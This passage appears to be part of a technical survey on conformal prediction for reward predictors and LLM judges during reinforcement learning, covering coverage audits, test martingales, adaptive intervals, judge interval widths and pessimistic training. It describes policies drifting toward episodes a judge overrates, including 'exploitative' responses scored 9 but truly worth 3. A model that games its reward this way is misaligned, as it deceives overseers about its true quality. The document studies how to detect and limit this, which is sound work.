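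Suppose the engineer treats ten or more misses as a warning. If coverage is still 90%, this rule gives a false warning 2.5% of the time. It detects a fall to 72%, as in the earlier example of exploitative responses, 93% of the time, but a fall to 85% only 21% of the time.

Training favours episodes with high predicted rewards, so the audit should also report coverage by predicted reward. For example, intervals could cover 74% of labels in the top fifth of predictions and 94% in the rest. Overall coverage is then exactly 90%, which hides the low coverage in the top fifth. If the next update doubles the share of these high-scoring episodes, overall coverage falls to 86%.

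A random sample of 50 contains only about ten episodes from the top fifth, which gives a standard error of at least 9 points for that group. The engineer can instead draw 25 episodes from the top fifth and 25 from the rest, which gives a standard error of 6 points in each group at 90% coverage. Weighting the two results by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an unbiased overall estimate with a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the random sample.

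*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a much larger check, on a small language model during 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. An answer key, which few tasks that need an expert's judgement have, supplied the true label for all 25,600 sampled answers. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not drift towards overrated answers on average.

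### Alarms without a fixed sample size

Repeating an ordinary test after every new label adds another chance of a false alarm. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the cases are exchangeable.

Each newly labelled episode gets a p-value, which is the share of all nonconformity scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. Random tie-breaking makes the p-values independent and uniform between 0 and 1 if the cases are exchangeable. Unusually large errors produce small p-values. A bettor starts with one unit of money, and each p-value p multiplies it by

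1 + ε(p − 0.5).

Before seeing p, the bettor chooses ε = −1 to bet on a small value, 1 to bet on a large one or 0 to skip the bet. Under exchangeability the average factor is 1, so no strategy has an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the engineer checks. No factor exceeds 1.5, so reaching 100 units takes at least 12 labels.

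In practice an alarm takes more labels. When Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between input and label in three data sets, their martingales raised an alarm after an average of 115 to 192 labels. A method that tracked the miss rate directly, with the same 1% limit, took 475 to 813. The advantage was much smaller when they required only that false alarms be at least 20,000 cases apart on average, with delays of 102 to 157 labels for the martingales and 111 to 193 for direct tracking.

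The ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. In a test on medical spending data, the alarm went off after a shift in the inputs even though the shift had raised coverage. Weighting the p-values by estimated likelihood ratios prevented this, and an alarm then meant that either the relation between inputs and labels had changed or the weights were wrong. The theorem behind the weighted version requires that new cases not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition the paper's first versions omitted. Training the policy step by step on the audit labels could violate this condition, so the engineer should keep these labels out of policy training.

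A machine judge can slightly reduce the number of expert labels needed to detect when a model's average loss exceeds a limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) computes the average loss from machine labels and uses the cases with true labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. In a test on a question-answering model, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases for the judge. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average loss since the start crossed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 when using true labels alone, so the judge saved about 30 expert labels.

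These alarms do not determine how wide the intervals should become. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) addresses this by running a separate betting test for every candidate threshold and rejecting thresholds with too much evidence against them.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the engineer can adjust the intervals after every label. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level αₜ. The interval for case t uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the earlier scores, and the next level is

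αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ (gamma) sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

The method has a coverage guarantee that requires no assumption about the data. When αₜ is below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the level rises. When αₜ is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Since no step is as large as γ, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates for T labels cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

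αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ · (αT − number of misses), with t = T.

Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

If the working level starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.05, this bound is 0.19 after 100 labels and 0.019 after 1,000. A bound of 0.19 is nearly useless for a target of 0.1, but it covers both too many misses and too few. The same sum gives a tighter limit on too many misses alone. Because the working level can't fall below −γ, the number of misses exceeds αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 3 here. With a target of 0.1, the intervals therefore miss at most 13 of the first 100 labels.

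Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 because it kept the working level fairly stable. At that value, the limit on extra misses is 21, so the intervals could miss up to 31 of the first 100 labels. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a coverage target of 90%, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive intervals performed well for all 12 stocks. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from the target for four of them, including during the 2008 financial crisis. But every trading day supplied a free label, so each window contained ten times as many labels as the engineer's calibration set.

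### What the long-run average leaves out

Infinite intervals can make up for earlier misses without providing any information. In an extreme case, a method could repeatedly report nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 90%, although it ignores the data.

Adaptive conformal inference can behave in a similar way if γ is large. At γ = 2, the two-sided bound after 100 labels is 0.0145, compared with 0.19 at γ = 0.05. But a miss at a working level of 0.1 lowers the level to −1.7, which makes the next nine intervals infinite. Five hits in a row from 0.1 would raise the level to 1.1 and make the next interval empty. A tight bound on the average therefore doesn't mean that the intervals are useful.

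Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a stricter measure. At each step, they calculate the probability that the current interval covers the next label, given all past data. The regret is the sum of the distances between these probabilities and 1 − α. With α = 0.1, an infinite interval adds 0.1 to the regret and an empty one adds 0.9, so the errors no longer cancel. If regret grows more slowly than the number of labels, long-run coverage approaches the target, but the reverse does not hold.

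Neither measure separates the cases that the policy favours from the rest. With 74% coverage in the top fifth of predictions and 94% elsewhere, the overall miss rate is 10%, so the adaptive method would not widen the intervals. The engineer can run a separate working level for the top fifth, but only about 20 of every 100 random labels would update it. With 20 labels, three misses beyond the expected two would raise the measured miss rate to 25%.

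### When labels arrive only sometimes

An expert is unlikely to rate every episode during training. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed intermittent quantile tracking for this situation. The method adjusts the margin q directly. If case t has a known probability pₜ of receiving a label, and the label arrives, the update is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(missₜ − α).

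Without a label, q doesn't change. Dividing by pₜ makes the average update the same as with full labelling. If the expert rates a random 10% of episodes and γ is 0.2 points, a miss widens the margin by 1.8 points and a hit narrows it by 0.2.

With a constant γ and scores between 0 and B, the paper bounds the gap between the average miss rate and α by

(B + max γ/pₜ)/(γT).

In the example, with B = 10, the bound is 0.06 after 1,000 episodes, of which about 100 have labels. The proof averages over which labels arrive, so the bound is best read as applying to the expected miss rate. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) also describes it as a guarantee of expected coverage. In a single run, a given stretch of 20 episodes has a 12% chance of containing no labels, and the margin cannot respond to a shift during such a stretch.

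Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon stock prices, revealing 10% of the labels. With small and medium step sizes, the intervals stayed narrow and coverage was close to the 90% target. With a large step size, dividing by pₜ made the intervals much wider without improving coverage.

They then used the method to decide when a robot should ask for help. The label was the expert's action instead of a reward, and the robot was more likely to ask when its interval was wide. The expert also stepped in at random 20% of the time. In simulation, the robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert later switched to a different goal. The share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60% with the conformal method but stayed near 30% with a method based on disagreement between several models. The conformal method's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, compared with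 100% and 40% for the other method.

This experiment changed the expert's behaviour, whereas policy training changes the episodes. Zhao and colleagues also changed the episodes by moving the robot's starting position, and the conformal method performed about as well as the alternatives. On a real robot that wiped a whiteboard, the method again triggered more requests for help after the expert switched from straight to zigzag strokes, and the retrained policy copied the zigzag more distinctly.

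Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a system that can either issue a prediction set or request a label, but never both for the same case. It requests labels at random for a share T^(−1/3) of the cases, about 292 out of 5,000, and uses them to compare a fixed list of thresholds. Expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most

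(2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where M is the number of thresholds. With six thresholds and 5,000 cases, this is 21.5 percentage points, so a chosen level of 90% guarantees only 68.5%.

Measured coverage was usually well above the bound. In a test on classifying unsafe prompts, the method used about 5% of the labels. Adaptive conformal inference used all of them and produced modestly smaller prediction sets at similar coverage. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires the sequence of cases to be fixed in advance, so it does not apply if the requested labels also train the policy. The bound of Gibbs and Candès still holds then, because the sum cancels for any sequence.

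Adaptive methods that track q need only a record of whether each interval contained the label. The expert could therefore answer yes or no instead of giving a rating, but mistakes would bias the margin. Suppose the target is 90% coverage. If the expert wrongly reports 5% of hits as misses, coverage settles at about 95%, and the intervals are wider than necessary. If the expert overlooks half the misses, coverage settles at 80%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies such errors.

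### Recalibrating on the newest labels

Instead of adjusting gradually, the engineer can discard the old calibration set, freeze the policy, collect expert labels for 50 of its outputs chosen at random, and run split conformal prediction again. This returns average coverage for that policy to the target, with the usual spread of about 4 points. The guarantee requires no likelihood ratios and applies to the current policy rather than to an average over training.

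Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed and training increases their standard deviation by half. The margin that used to cover 90% of labels then covers 73%. With γ = 0.005 and a large old calibration set, adaptive conformal inference takes roughly 135 labels to bring coverage up to 85% and 200 to reach 88%. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces these figures to about 14 and 20, but once the method is near the new level, a single miss makes about the next five intervals infinite. Fifty fresh labels are enough to recalibrate without this instability, but the engineer has no valid intervals while collecting them.

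Recalibration works less well if the policy changes while the labels come in. Suppose the expert rates ten episodes per policy version, and each update changes the probability that a score falls below any given margin by at most one percentage point. The latest 50 labels come from five versions, which are between one and five updates behind the next policy. Old labels can lower coverage by up to about 3 points on average. Using the latest 250 labels instead reduces the random spread in coverage from about 4 points to 2, but raises the possible loss from old labels to 13 points.

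Liang and colleagues choose the amount of data automatically. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and more labels, and calibrates each round on the labels from the previous one. After every label, it examines all recent stretches of the current round. If a stretch of m labels contains h hits, the algorithm declares a shift when

|h − (1 − α)m|/√m

exceeds a threshold, and then starts again with short rounds.

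With N abrupt changes over T labels, this algorithm's regret grows as √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. If m labels separate one change from the next, the average regret per label is proportional to 1/√m. Liang and colleagues also proved that no method that sets its margin from past scores can achieve a better rate in the worst case, so a better update rule cannot make up for having few labels per policy version.

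DriftOCP was tested against adaptive conformal inference on simulated streams of 10,000 labels, with sudden changes in noise, gradual changes or none. In adaptive conformal inference, large steps followed the shifts quickly but made the margin unstable, while small steps lagged behind. DriftOCP performed about as well as the best step size for each stream, which a user could not have known in advance.

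However, its shift detector needs many labels. At the threshold of 4 used in the experiments, detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 72% typically takes almost 500 labels. The threshold in the theorem is at least 28, so high that even 900 consecutive misses would not trigger the detector. An engineer who trains the policy doesn't need a detector, because they know when each update happens.

Fresh labels can also improve the reward predictor. In a second set of simulations by Liang and colleagues, the input distribution changed twice, and a linear model that kept learning from new labels had narrower intervals and steadier coverage than one fitted only at the start. Their theory for the model that keeps learning assumes that the cases are independent and that no single label changes the model much. Cases from a policy that learns from the same labels are not independent. When labels are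 scarce, it is safer to retrain the predictor on one part of the new labels and calibrate on the rest.

The more often the policy is updated, the fewer expert labels are available for each recalibration. With 200 fresh labels, the engineer can use 50 after each of four updates, but only ten after each of 20, just above the minimum of nine. With ten labels, the largest error sets the margin, and the standard deviation of coverage is about 8 percentage points, twice what it is with 50 labels.

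## How wide are the intervals in practice?

An interval can have the promised coverage and still be too wide to use. On a rating scale from 1 to 5, the interval from 1 to 5 contains every label but gives no information about the case. Widths can be compared fairly only between methods that reach the target coverage, because any method can narrow its intervals by missing the label more often. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the usual standard as the smallest length among intervals whose coverage is at least 1 − α.

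### Sources of width

Label noise limits how narrow the intervals can be. If an expert's ratings on a 1-to-5 scale have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, even a perfect predictor needs a margin of 1.64 × 0.7 = 1.15 points on each side for 90% coverage, so its intervals are 2.3 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. If the label is the average of three independent ratings, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.4 points and the width to 1.3.

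Errors in the predictor come on top of this floor. If they are normal and independent of the noise, the variances add:

width = 2 · 1.64 · √(noise² + error²),

where both terms are standard deviations. A predictor with an error of 0.7 points needs intervals 3.3 points wide. Halving its error saves 0.7 points of width, and eliminating the other half saves only 0.3 more.

A small calibration set widens the interval on average, but its larger effect is to make the width vary from one calibration set to another. With 50 cases and normal errors, the 90% margin is on average about 3% wider than with unlimited calibration data, and its standard deviation across calibration sets is 12%. With nine cases, the margin is 12% too wide on average and the standard deviation is 28%. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) bounds the extra length for a fixed predictor. With 1,000 calibration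 cases and 90% confidence, the interval is at most as long as the shortest constant-width interval with 94% coverage. For normal errors, this makes it at most 14% longer than the shortest 90% interval.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, include the training data as well. They study quantile regression with n training and m calibration cases, and assume that the true quantiles are linear in the inputs. The expected gap between the actual length and the ideal one is then at most of the order of

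1/√n + 1/(α²n) + 1/√m + exp(−α²m).

Lowering α from 10% to 5% quadruples the second term, so stricter coverage needs more training labels as well as more calibration labels.

A poor choice of nonconformity score can make intervals wider than necessary even when the predictor is informative. If the predictor in the example above also overrates every case by one point, using the absolute error of its raw output as the score gives an interval 4.5 points wide, which is wider than the whole scale. Subtracting the average error, estimated on the training labels, from the output reduces the width to 3.3 points.

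Policy-induced shift, unlike these four causes, widens the intervals only when the user corrects for it, for instance by weighting.

### Language models that grade text

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* measured interval widths for three language-model judges that grade text on a 1-to-5 scale. The data included 1,600 summaries of news articles and 1,400 summaries of dialogues, with three human ratings averaged for each of consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Four other data sets of about 200 cases each had human ratings of the overall quality of a piece of reasoning. The researchers predicted the human label from the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to the five scores. They compared nine conformal methods at a 90% coverage target, using 30 random splits of each data set into calibration and test halves.

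The table shows the average interval width, with coverage in brackets, for one judge (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) and five of the methods. The last two columns are reasoning datasets: e-SNLI, which concerns whether one sentence follows from another, and DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic.

| Method | Consistency of news summaries | Coherence of news summaries | e-SNLI | DROP |
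|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 1.16 (94%) | 2.67 (93%) | 2.97 (96%) | 3.83 (96%) |
| Quantile regression, separate tails | 1.30 (95%) | 2.72 (93%) | 2.86 (96%) | 3.95 (99%) |
| Histogram of likely labels (CHR) | 0.82 (91%) | 2.23 (87%) | 1.38 (72%) | 1.95 (78%) |
| Calibration weighted by similarity (LVD) | 0.97 (93%) | 2.43 (91%) | 2.24 (91%) | 2.62 (88%) |
| Neural network over score bins (R2CCP) | 0.69 (90%) | 2.30 (90%) | 1.85 (88%) | 2.29 (86%) |

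An interval of 0.69 points for consistency is narrow enough to tell a good summary from a mediocre one. On DROP, the two methods that reached the target coverage gave intervals that spanned nearly the whole scale. The histogram method's intervals were half as wide, but they missed 22% of the labels.

Sample size alone cannot explain the shortfall, although the researchers suggest that the small reasoning sets led to poor calibration. With random splits, a method that uses separate cases for fitting and calibration covers at least 90% on average, however small the data set. More likely, some methods fell short because they used the same cases for both steps. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, which follows the same protocol with images, describes training its predictor on the calibration set.

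Rounding the ends of the intervals to possible ratings raised coverage. With another judge, coverage of the similarity-weighted method on e-SNLI rose from 86% to 96%, while the average width stayed at 1.91. For example, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole-number rating, 3, but rounding its ends to 2 and 4 includes those ratings too.

Two of the nine methods used the judge's score probabilities without first fitting them to human labels. For the fluency of news summaries, one of these methods produced intervals 1.78 points wide that contained only 14% of the labels. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was off by almost two points on average. R2CCP, which learns the relation between the judge's probabilities and the labels, produced intervals only 0.91 points wide that contained 91% of the labels. A biased judge can still support narrow intervals if the bias is regular enough to learn.

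### How much raters disagree

Part of the difference between consistency and relevance comes from the human raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) analysed the same news summaries and estimated the reliability of a single expert's rating, which is the share of its variance that does not come from the individual rater. Reliability was 0.90 for consistency, 0.73 for fluency, 0.56 for coherence and 0.45 for relevance. Averaging three experts' ratings raised it to 0.96 for consistency and 0.71 for relevance.

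If the labels are normally distributed, a perfect predictor shrinks the interval to √(1 − reliability) times its width without a predictor. That is 54% of the width for the averaged relevance ratings and 19% for consistency. These minimum widths may be too narrow for an expert who works alone, because the experts saw each other's first scores before they rated a second time.

Noise varies just as much between tasks. In three benchmarks for language-model judges, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found only partial agreement between raters on 29% to 60% of the items and little agreement on 3% to 50%. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine raters scored 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so wide intervals on those responses would have to come from the predictor rather than from disagreement between raters.

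*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* also treated a human rater as the predictor, picking one of the three ratings at random and calibrating an interval around it for the average of all three. For relevance of the news summaries, the rater's interval was 2.0 points wide, about the same as the judges' intervals of 1.97 to 2.14. The noise floor, which is the width a perfect predictor would get, is lower because the single rating is itself noisy. If the raters' noise is independent and equally large, one rating typically differs from the average of three by 0.82 noise standard deviations, and a perfect predictor by 0.58. The floor for relevance would then be about 1.4 points. This estimate is rough, since averages of three whole numbers move in steps of a third, but it suggests that a better judge could narrow the interval by up to 0.6 points.

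The judges in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may already give narrower intervals. A larger model does not guarantee this. With the same prompt, GPT-4o gave slightly wider intervals for coherence than GPT-4o mini, at 3.09 points compared with 2.97.

The choice of raters can affect interval width more than the noise in their ratings does. Narayanan's largest judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers on the same summaries. Intervals for the crowdworkers' ratings would therefore be nearly as wide as with no judge, even though those ratings contain little noise. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.83.

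### Judges that see images

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Its main benchmark has 5,717 answers to questions about images, in 14 task categories. Each answer has a whole-number rating from one person. With the 7-billion-parameter judge LLaVA-Critic, R2CCP reached 90.0% coverage at an average width of 3.05 points, which is 76% of the 4 points between the lowest and highest rating. Plain split conformal prediction reached 89.5% coverage at an average width of 3.23 points.

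The intervals from the two quantile-regression methods averaged 3.95 points wide and had 99.6% coverage. After rounding, both methods returned the interval from 1 to 5 for every answer. The judge's probabilities predicted the outer quantiles poorly, and the calibration step compensated by widening every interval. R2CCP used the same data and judge, so the extra 0.9 points of width came entirely from the method.

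Even the narrower intervals give little more information than intervals made without a judge. Only 11% of the answers have the lowest rating, so the interval from 2 to 5 covers 89% of the labels and has a width of 3. Extending it to the full scale for about a tenth of the answers, chosen at random, raises the coverage to 90% and the average width to 3.11. The intervals from LLaVA-Critic are 2% narrower than that, and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three judges, are 8% narrower, with an average width of 2.85.

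More calibration data would not have helped much. When the researchers cut the calibration set from 4,001 cases to 1,715, the interval width changed only from 3.05 to 2.98, and coverage fell to 88.7%.

When the researchers calibrated each task separately, interval widths ranged from 2.08 for judgements about the look of an image to 3.50 for questions about infographics. The order of the tasks by width was similar for all three judges. Calibrating easy, medium and hard tasks as separate groups narrowed the rounded intervals for easy tasks from 3.55 to 2.96 points. It widened those for hard tasks from 3.63 to 3.78 and raised their coverage from 96.7% to 98.2%.

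On a second benchmark, Polaris, the same judge and method gave intervals 0.68 points wide at 89.9% coverage, 4.5 times narrower than on the first. Polaris consists of 8,726 image captions, each with an average rating from several people. The paper attributes the narrower intervals to the clearer task and cleaner labels, but both changed between benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

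The captions also seem to include many easy cases. The judge gave the exact rating for 99.6% of the captions in the lowest category, at most 64% of those in any other category, and 81% overall, so at least 47% of the captions must have the lowest rating. The width of the intervals also depends on the judge. With Phi-4, a larger model without special training as a judge, the intervals on a sample of the same captions were 3.60 points wide.

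### Ranking and scoring

A judge can put answers in roughly the right order and still give uninformative intervals. Among the 14 image tasks, questions about charts had the highest correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, 0.51, but an interval width of 3.08. A task based on Wikipedia images had a correlation of 0.16 but narrower intervals, with a width of 2.38.

The reason is that correlation measures error relative to the spread of the labels, while width measures it in points. If labels and predictions are jointly normal, the labels have standard deviation s and the correlation is ρ, the best linear prediction leaves an error with standard deviation

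s · √(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.51, this is 0.86s, so using the judge narrows the interval by only 14%. A judge with the same correlation orders two random answers correctly 67% of the time. Halving the width requires a correlation of 0.87. Intervals can also be narrow when the judge has no skill, if nearly all answers to a task deserve similar ratings.

When a predictor makes the same error on every answer to a prompt, it can rank those answers correctly but still score them badly. Suppose it gives two answers to one prompt 3 and 4 points when they deserve 1 and 2, and two answers to another prompt 2 and 3 points when they deserve 4 and 5. It ranks both pairs correctly, but every score is off by two points. Best-of-N selection would work well with this predictor because it only compares answers to the same prompt. A rule that accepts any answer with a predicted score of at least 3 would accept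 both bad answers to the first prompt, but only the better answer to the second.

### Combining several judges

Averaging judges can reduce predictor error if their errors are at least partly independent, but it doesn't reduce label noise. In the example where predictor error and label noise are 0.7 points each, averaging three judges with fully independent errors would narrow the interval from 3.3 to 2.7 points.

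*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined the three text judges from the earlier study on the same data. The method calibrates separate conformal intervals for each judge on 40% of the cases. It averages the lower ends and the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have agreed better with the others. It then calibrates the combined interval on another 10% of the cases, using the distance by which a label falls outside the interval as the nonconformity score, and tests on the remaining half.

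Combining the judges changed interval width and coverage little. With R2CCP, the combined intervals for consistency were 0.66 points wide with 90.7% coverage, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 points and 90.4% to 90.9% for the single judges. For coherence, the combined intervals were 2.44 points wide, while the best single judge's were 2.30 points wide with slightly higher coverage. Liu describes the combined results as more stable because their coverage stays above the lowest of any single judge.

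When the three judges are combined, the interval widths and coverages are very close to the plain averages of the single judges' figures, even where average coverage is far below the target. On one reasoning set, the histogram method covered 73%, 77% and 73% with the single judges and 74% with the combination. The final calibration step should have raised the combination's coverage to at least 90%, so the results are not good evidence for the method as described.

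Pooling judges did not narrow the intervals for images either. When *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used the score probabilities of all three judges as inputs to one predictor, the intervals averaged 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone.

### What wide intervals can still decide

Many decisions only require knowing whether the label is above or below a threshold. Suppose the robot's engineer accepts episodes with a rating of at least 5 out of 10. With a margin of 1.8 points, the engineer can accept episodes with predictions of 6.8 or more and reject those with predictions below 3.2, leaving the rest for the expert to rate. If the predictions are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the expert rates 57% of the episodes.

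An automatic decision can be wrong only when the interval misses the label, so on average at most 10% of all episodes are decided wrongly. If all the misses fell among the 43% of episodes that the expert never sees, nearly a quarter of the automatic decisions could be wrong. The engineer should have the expert rate a random sample of those episodes.

Rejecting clearly bad outcomes works when the judge recognises them. On the image captions, LLaVA-Critic gave the lowest score to almost all of the worst captions but to fewer than 2% of those with a rating of 4 or 5. On the 14 image tasks, it overrated the worst answers by 1.7 points on average and gave the lowest score to only 33% of them. The unrounded intervals contained the label for just 53% of the worst answers. Since no rating is lower than 1, the lower end of the interval was too high in each of these misses. The worst answers made up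 12% of the test cases but 58% of all misses.

Interval width is a less reliable warning of error. Pan and colleagues use it to give uncertain responses less weight in training, which assumes that predictions with wide intervals are unreliable. On the image tasks, the average width was 2.98 points when the judge's score was exactly right and 2.89 when it was wrong by four points, so sending the cases with the widest intervals to an expert would not have found the worst errors. Width differed much more clearly between tasks, so the engineer could use it to decide which kinds of case need an expert.

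Two candidates clearly differ if their intervals do not overlap. On a 4-point scale, two intervals that are each 3.05 points wide always overlap, so they cannot separate even the best answer from the worst. Intervals 0.7 points wide can separate many pairs.

Calibrating the difference between two candidates can tell them apart at a smaller gap than comparing their intervals. Each calibration case is a pair of answers to one prompt, and the nonconformity score is the error in the predicted difference. If errors are independent and normal, the robot's engineer could separate two episodes whose predictions differ by 2.5 points, while comparing intervals requires 3.6. Errors shared by both candidates cancel, which reduces the required gap further. However, calibrating on random pairs doesn't guarantee coverage for the two highest-scoring candidates out of 64.

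### Widths without a policy change

All three studies of model judges split each data set at random, so the calibration and test answers came from the same mixture of systems. None of the answers came from a policy trained on the judge's scores. The reported widths therefore do not account for policy-induced shift.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an idea of how much a shift can matter, although the shift was between kinds of text, not policies. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, intervals for consistency scores that were calibrated on news summaries were 0.54 points wide and contained only 18% of the labels for dialogue summaries. Intervals calibrated on dialogue summaries had to be 1.84 points wide to cover 90%.

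In the other direction, intervals calibrated on dialogues were 1.84 points wide on the news summaries but covered only 67% of the labels, because they were often in the wrong place. Intervals calibrated on news were only 0.69 points wide and covered 91%.

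## Can a policy be trained on the lower end of the interval?

The lower end of the interval seems like a natural replacement for the predicted reward in policy training. Training favours episodes that the predictor overrates, so an engineer might subtract the likely overestimate from the predicted reward and train on the result. If the lower bound still held as the policy changed, the policy could earn a high training reward only by producing episodes that the expert rates highly.

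### Constant and varying margins

With plain split conformal prediction, training on the lower end of the interval gives the same policy as training on the prediction f(x). The lower end is f(x) − q, with the same q for every episode, so the ranking of episodes stays the same and best-of-N selection returns the same response. A policy that produces each episode with probability proportional to exp(λ·f(x)) times its probability under the behaviour policy doesn't change either, because subtracting q multiplies every term by exp(−λq), which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Choosing a smaller α therefore increases q without changing the policy.

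A constant margin does matter if the engineer subtracts it more times from some episodes than from others. Suppose the predictor scores each step, the average step earns 0.5 points and the margin is 0.8. Each extra step then lowers the robot's total by 0.3 points on average, so the robot learns to end the episode as soon as possible.

Conformalized quantile regression gives intervals whose width varies with the input, but its calibration step doesn't affect the policy. The lower end is lo(x) − q, where lo(x) is the fitted lower quantile and q is a constant set by calibration. Subtracting the same q from every reward doesn't change which policy scores highest, so training on the lower end is equivalent to training on lo(x). Calibration changes what the engineer can guarantee about the bound, but the policy depends only on how well lo(x) was fitted.

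Calibration affects the policy when q multiplies an estimate of uncertainty, as in the lower bound f(x) − q·u(x). Suppose a slow trip has a predicted reward of 6.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and a fast trip has 6.8 and 1.5. With q = 1.3, the lower bounds are 5.75 for the slow trip and 4.85 for the fast one, so the policy learns to go slowly. With any q below 0.4, it would learn to go fast. The choice of α sets how much predicted reward the policy gives up to avoid uncertainty, but u(x) determines which episodes count as uncertain. If u(x) is a poor estimate, the intervals still have valid average coverage, but they may steer the policy towards the wrong episodes.

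### What pessimistic learning requires

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes, has a theory of this kind of caution, called pessimism. In its simplest form, an agent chooses one action a with an unknown expected reward μ(a), and has a lower bound L(a) for each action. Let â be the action with the highest bound and a* the action with the highest expected reward. If every bound is valid, then

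μ(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*).

The first step holds because the bound is valid at â, and the second because â has the highest bound. The agent therefore loses at most μ(a*) − L(a*) by choosing â. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, this guarantee depends only on how far the bound underestimates the best action's reward. Bad actions with very uncertain rewards don't weaken the guarantee, because their bounds are low.

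Suppose one action has an expected rating of 6 and 100 labels, and nine others have an expected rating of 5 and one label each. The ratings have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the highest average rating chooses one of the nine worse actions almost 80% of the time, because at least one of them usually gets a lucky rating. If the agent first subtracts 2.58/√N from each average, where N is the number of labels for that action, it chooses a worse action less than 1% of the time. All ten averages are within these margins of their expected ratings with at least 90% probability.

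Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to many steps. At each step, the learner estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and subtracts an error bound Γ. With probability 1 − ξ, Γ must bound the error for every state, action and step at once. When it does, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of Γ over the steps the best policy would take. Over 100 steps with Γ = 0.05, for example, the loss is at most 10 points.

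The lower bounds have to hold everywhere because nobody knows in advance which action will have the highest bound. This requirement also applies when the goal is something other than expected reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) allows goals that depend on the whole distribution of rewards, and its guarantee still needs an error bound that holds for every candidate policy simultaneously.

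Pessimism also doesn't make up for missing data. If the recordings contain nothing like the best policy's behaviour, Γ is large along that policy's path and the guarantee is weak. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes this as the main constraint on offline learning, since the learner can only use the data it is given.

### What conformal prediction provides instead

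A 90% conformal bound can fail in 10% of cases, and those may be the cases with the highest bounds. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses are exploitative, with a predicted reward of 9 and a true label of 3. With a margin of 1.3, their lower bound is 7.7. If the bound holds for 95% of ordinary responses and none of the exploitative ones, its overall coverage is 0.95 × 95%, or just over 90%. If few ordinary responses have a bound as high as 7.7, training on the bound still makes exploitative responses more common, and coverage falls towards zero.

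Varying the interval widths does not remove this problem. In the earlier example of 16 equally good candidates whose bounds fail independently, the reward of the candidate with the highest bound still falls below that bound 81% of the time, however the widths are chosen. Better widths can reduce only the size of the error. Requiring 90% coverage for each individual response would not help with independent failures either, even if it were possible without further assumptions.

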